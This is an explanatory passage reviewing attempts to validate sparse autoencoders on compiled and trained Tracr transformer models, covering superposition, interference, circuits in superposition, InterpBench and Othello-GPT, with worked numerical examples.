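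Smith's argument shows that the compressed models do not run the program exactly, but not that they run a different one. A model that follows every step of the program but has some interference, as expected with superposition, would also make mistakes. Requiring perfect accuracy could therefore rule out the models the team wanted. Smith gives no accuracy figures and doesn't describe what the manual inspection found, so it's hard to tell how far these models departed from the program.

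Even perfect accuracy would not show that a compressed model still runs the original algorithm, as the nearly perfect `sort_unique` model illustrates. A researcher also has to compare the internal steps and decide which differences matter. The compressed `sort_unique` model stores the target position as a single number instead of a one-hot code. This is more than a relabelling, even by a more lenient measure than the one Lindner and colleagues used. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) check how well a linear transformation can turn one model's activations into another's, and the reverse. A linear transformation can turn a one-hot position into a single number, but it can't turn the number back into a one-hot code.

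### Why an unfaithful model ruins the test

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on the compressed `sort_unique` model. According to the program, `target_pos` should appear as several features, one for each position, but the SAE finds a single direction whose strength rises with the position. Scored against the program, the SAE has missed nearly all of these features. But if the compressed model really does store the position as one number, the SAE is correct and the program is the wrong reference for scoring it.

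The error can also go the other way, because an SAE might split that single number into several features, one for each range of values, and score well for matching a one-hot code that the model no longer uses. In either case, the researcher would have to reverse-engineer the compressed model by hand to find out whether the SAE was at fault, which is the work that starting from a known program was meant to avoid.

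Smith wrote that the problems were "not necessarily insurmountable", but that they made the scheme much more ambiguous and confusing than the team wanted in a toy setting, so the team gave up on it. This was sensible given how little overlap the method produced, even though at least one of the problems had a likely remedy.

### Later attempts to keep the program intact

Gupta and colleagues objected that linear compression leaves the structure of a compiled Tracr model unchanged, including components that are entirely zero. To get a more realistic model, they instead trained a new transformer to follow the same steps as the compiled one.

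Gupta and colleagues train new transformers using interchange interventions. In each intervention, the researcher runs a model on one input but replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with the output it would have had on another input. If the new transformer follows the program, its answer should change in the same way as the compiled model's answer does after the matching replacement. An earlier form of this training intervened only on components that had a counterpart in the program. Gupta and colleagues found that the other components could still affect the answer, so the resulting models did not correctly implement the circuit. Their strict version also intervenes on those components and penalises any change in the answer.

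The strict version worked on Gupta and colleagues' 16 main Tracr programs. Components outside the circuit had little effect on the output in the main tests, although some did affect it when the researchers set their activations to zero. The strict version failed on 21 of the 30 additional Tracr programs tried for *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), because the trained models didn't reproduce the programs' behaviour on new inputs. Another program took too long to compile, which left eight usable.

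Faithful models of Tracr programs are therefore possible, but these don't provide the test that Smith wanted. The training fixes which heads and MLP layers perform each step, but not which directions in the residual stream represent each variable, so there is no list of true directions to compare with an SAE's dictionary. Gupta and colleagues suggest training at the level of subspaces as future work. They also left SAEs out of their evaluation because each model performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition.

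## Does a model with only one task need superposition, and what can be tested instead?

In Google DeepMind's update, Smith also argued that even a better method of compressing Tracr models might produce little superposition, because a model that always does the same task gains little by overlapping its variables.

The argument is that overlap does little harm only when the overlapping features are rarely active at the same time. A language model has many such features because it can do many tasks, and any one text calls for only a few of them. Circuits for two tasks that seldom come up together can therefore use overlapping directions with little harm. In Smith's words, models can exploit sparsity "because tasks are sparse, not because activations are sparse within a task".

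A Tracr model runs the same program on every input and needs all the program's variables each time, so any overlap between them would keep causing errors. Smith offered this as a reason for doubt rather than a proof, writing that it was "not at all obvious" that superposition would be natural in such a model.

### Alternating and simultaneous interference

Suppose two features have directions of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.3. Whenever the second feature is active at strength 1, it adds 0.3 to the reading of the first, a squared error of 0.09. If the second feature is always active, the mean squared error is also 0.09. If it is active on 1% of inputs, the mean falls to 0.0009. (A fixed offset could cancel an error that never changed, but the variables of a program change from input to input.)

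For more detail, Smith points to an appendix by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which distinguishes two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when only one of two overlapping features is present, and the model has to tell which. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present, and the model has to avoid reading either as stronger than it is. With two features A and B that are either on or off, and the same cosine of 0.3, the readings of A are:

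| active features | correct value of A | reading of A | reading after an offset of −0.3 and a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| A and B | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

The offset and ReLU remove the alternating interference, since A's value is 0 whenever A is absent, but they don't remove the simultaneous interference. When A is present, its value is still 0.7 without B and 1 with B, and multiplying by a constant can't make these equal. The next layer has to give the same output for medium and high values and a different output for low ones, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as much harder for a network's usual nonlinear functions.

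The two kinds also depend differently on how common the features are. If A and B are independent and each is active with probability p, exactly one is active with probability 2p(1 − p), and both are active with probability p²:

| p | exactly one active | both active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1.98% | 0.01% |

For rare features, alternating interference and the benefit of representing a feature are both roughly proportional to p, so making features rarer barely changes the balance between them. Simultaneous interference falls much faster as features become rarer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether a model uses superposition, and that it hardly matters for features that are rare and uncorrelated.

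They also argue that interference does more damage to continuous features than to binary ones, because a small value of one feature can look like a large value of another. The output of `frac_prevs` is an example. On the input "a b c a x", it should be 1/5 at the last token, where `is_x` is 1. If the directions for `frac_prevs` and `is_x` had a cosine of 0.3, the reading would be 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which is the correct answer for "a x". No threshold can correct this error, because 0.5 is a valid value.

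### Overlap within a single task

Smith's argument works for variables like these two, but not for the separate values of a categorical variable. A token can't be at position 1 and position 3 at once, so the features for those positions never interfere by being active together. Gurnee and colleagues call mutually exclusive features an extreme case well suited to superposition.

Five position values could share two dimensions without error. If their directions are evenly spaced around a circle, the readout is 1 for the correct position, 0.31 for its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two. Adding −0.31 and applying a ReLU then leaves only the correct position active. A model can therefore have superposition while doing a single task, and the position entries in the compressed `frac_prevs` model did overlap. But that model's frozen layers have no such ReLU to remove the interference from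 their inputs.

The choice of inputs also affects how often each variable is zero. If only 1% of the tokens are "x", `is_x` is almost always zero, even though the program never changes. Making "x" rare has less effect on `frac_prevs`, which stays above zero for every token after the first "x".

These exceptions narrow Smith's claim but don't overturn it, because the claim was about overlap between different variables of a circuit, and the values of one variable are an easier case. The exceptions would also be a limited test for SAEs, because a few mutually exclusive features in a small space are not much harder than the TMS models that SAEs already solved.

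### When overlap between co-occurring features helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) present a stronger challenge in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They found that overlap between features that occur together can improve a model's readings. Suppose two features are always on or off together, and a model stores both along one dimension, each with a direction of length 1/√2. Each feature's reading is then half its own strength plus half the other's. When both are on at strength 1, both readings are 1, and half of each comes from interference. The arrangement fails only if one feature appears without the other, because both then read 1/2.

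Prieto and colleagues looked for this effect in real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding stop words such as "the", and recorded which appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained a TMS-style model to compress and reconstruct these lists, so each word was a known feature.

Co-occurring words often helped to reconstruct one another. For example, "December" contributed to the output for "Christmas". The model reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames poorly when each word was the only input, but much better in context. In 81% of the test samples containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. A negative offset and a ReLU suppressed the output for "Beatles" when similar words appeared without it, so the model used helpful interference while filtering out harmful interference.

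The effect was strongest when the model had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. In a smaller experiment with 12 artificial features, models with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features according to their correlations. Models with six to ten dimensions instead placed features in pairs of opposite directions, which rely on the ReLU to remove interference. With 12 dimensions, the features no longer overlapped.

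The harm from overlap between features that are active together depends on how much they vary independently. In the compressed `frac_prevs` model, the token "x" and `is_x` always have the same value, and they shared some space. `frac_prevs` and `is_x` are correlated too, but the program needs to distinguish cases in which one changes and the other doesn't, and helpful interference can't provide that information.

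It is also an awkward test for SAEs, because an SAE may merge variables that always rise and fall together. Prieto and colleagues suggest evaluating SAEs on their word data, which has an advantage over the Tracr models because most of the words sometimes appear without the words they usually occur with. However, their model only stores and reconstructs words and does not compute anything with them.

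### Packing many circuits into one network

Smith's argument also implies that a better place to look for superposition would be a model with many known circuits, only a few of which are active at a time. Bushnaq and Mendel described a way to build one in Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024). They pack many small networks, each of which does its own task, into a larger network that has too few neurons to give each one a separate set.

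The method represents each small neuron with several large ones and averages their values. Some of those large neurons also serve other circuits, and have the wrong value when one of those circuits is active. If few circuits are active, most of the large neurons are still correct and the average is close to the right value.

The original calculation underestimated how errors grow from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) corrected it with a slightly different construction. For a network with D neurons per layer, small circuits with d neurons per layer, and at most z circuits active at once, the maximum number of circuits is approximately

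```
T_max  ≈  (1 / z²) · (D / d)²
```

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Doubling the width of the network quadruples the number of circuits it can hold, whereas a network that gave each circuit its own neurons could hold only twice as many. Doubling the number of active circuits cuts the maximum to a quarter. The formula assumes that z is far smaller than D/d, so it offers nothing for a network whose circuits are all active all the time.

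Within each circuit, the construction follows the same reasoning as Smith's argument. It keeps the neurons of one circuit apart, because they tend to be active together, and lets neurons from different circuits overlap. But Bushnaq and Mendel chose this design, so it doesn't show what a network would learn in training. They say that real networks probably don't work exactly this way, and that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in a way that would encourage it.

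*Circuits in Superposition 2* also shows how much a storage test like TMS leaves out. A layer can store exponentially many features in D dimensions if later layers don't have to compute with them, but the number of circuits grows only with the square of D. The largest errors come from noise that passes through inactive circuits and back into active ones. These errors don't appear until the second layer, so they would be absent from a toy model with a single layer of computation.

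Bushnaq and Mendel hoped that somebody would write a more sophisticated Tracr on this basis, which would give researchers overlapping circuits with a known design. The required network size is an obstacle. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tests the corrected framework on a network with hand-set weights that performs many rotations of two-dimensional inputs. The framework worked when T(d/D)² was below about 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d is the width of each circuit and D is the width of the network. Superposition also requires T to be greater than D/d, so together these conditions require D to be more than 250 times d. For circuits four neurons wide, the network would have to be more than 1,000 neurons wide before any superposition was possible.

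### SAEs on uncompressed Tracr models

Smith's team had not ruled out the sanity check with uncompressed Tracr models, but gave it a low priority. About a month after Smith's write-up, O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, used SAEs on uncompressed Tracr models for a different purpose, to find out which attention heads take part in a task.

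The method compares positive examples, on which the model uses the circuit, with negative examples, on which it doesn't. It trains an SAE on the outputs of the attention heads and labels each output with its most active SAE entry. A head that produces many labels found only in the positive examples probably belongs to the circuit. On the language model GPT-2 Small, the negative examples were altered sentences. For instance, a sentence about Elon and Sam would end with a third person giving something away, so no next word was obvious.

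O'Neill and Bui compiled four Tracr programs, which reverse a list, compute `frac_prevs`, sort a list, and sort a list by token frequency. They scored the method by ROC AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen part of the circuit above a randomly chosen part outside it. The score was 1.0 on all four programs and about 0.85 on GPT-2 Small for the task with the names.

We can learn little about SAEs from the perfect score because of how O'Neill and Bui made the negative examples. A Tracr model has only one task, so no input turns its circuit off, and they had to change the activations directly. Each attention head has three sets of weights, which produce its query, key and value vectors. If a set had any nonzero weights, they replaced its vectors with zeros. If the weights were all zero, they added random noise. This put the answer into the data, so checking which vectors were zero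 in the negative examples would probably have worked just as well. O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that they should expect good results on a relatively simple task like this.

They also didn't check whether any SAE entry corresponded to a variable such as `is_x`. The sanity check Smith had in mind would compare the dictionary with the program's variables, and finding the active heads doesn't do that.

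### Trained models with known circuits

Smith wrote that if the team wanted to study known circuits in superposition, it would probably look at models trained on toy tasks instead of relying on Tracr's ground truth. *InterpBench*, by Gupta and colleagues, combines both approaches in a collection of 86 trained models. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of a circuit found in GPT-2.

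Gupta and colleagues assign each attention head in the compiled model to a random head in the same layer of the new model, and each MLP to the MLP in the same layer. The new model has up to four heads per layer, so some have no role in the program. They train the new model until it gives the right answer after every interchange intervention on held-out inputs.

This still doesn't determine the feature directions. If one head computes `is_x` and a later head reads it, both heads could switch to a different direction without changing any answer, including the answers after each intervention. Training can settle on any of these directions, so a researcher can't use the program to determine which one an SAE should find. The researcher could train a linear probe for `is_x`, but this would compare the SAE with another estimate rather than a ground truth.

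Gupta and colleagues suggested making the benchmark more realistic by having each model implement many circuits, which would also address Smith's objection. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tried this in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*. They designed four simple tasks: checking whether parentheses balance, checking whether there are more left than right parentheses, and two kinds of duplicate removal. They then trained circuits for several of these tasks into one transformer. A token at the start of each input indicates the task, so only one task is active at a time. They gave the circuits separate attention heads but shared MLPs, hoping that single neurons would serve several tasks.

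Anders and Garriga-Alonso ran out of time before they could check whether this had happened or train SAEs for the planned test. With at most four small tasks, the model may also have had enough capacity to keep them separate. The researchers also recognised that if an SAE failed to find the expected features, either the SAE or the training meant to install the circuits could be at fault. Smith's team had faced the same ambiguity with compressed Tracr models.

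### Othello-GPT and the move to practical tasks

Smith's remaining suggestion was to train SAEs on a well-studied model of a toy task, such as Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts the next move in the board game Othello. Researchers can work out the correct state of every square at any point in a game from the moves so far, but they don't automatically know how the model represents it.

Gurnee and colleagues describe how this caused confusion about Othello-GPT. The first researchers to study the model could read the board from its activations only with nonlinear probes, which suggested that it did not store the board as simple directions. Later work found that it did. The model predicts moves for both players, and it records whether a square belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not whether the square is black or white. An SAE scored on finding "this square is black"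 would have done badly even if it had found exactly the features the model uses.

Researchers had already begun applying SAEs to Othello-GPT by the time of Smith's write-up. O'Neill and Bui describe a 2024 study by He and colleagues that used SAE features to trace what the attention heads contribute to circuits. They read the study as suggesting that the features tended to respond to several unrelated things.

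Google DeepMind's 2024 update also included a more practical test, in which Conmy and Nanda used SAEs to steer GPT-2 XL. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. A single SAE feature for anger produced more angry text than an existing steering vector did, for the same damage to the model's general performance. When the goal was to make the model write about weddings, hand-picked SAE features did much worse than the existing vector, but removing irrelevant features from that vector improved it.

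In March 2025, the team announced that it was lowering the priority of SAE research. It cited results on practical tasks, not the Tracr work. In the main test, SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from the training data.
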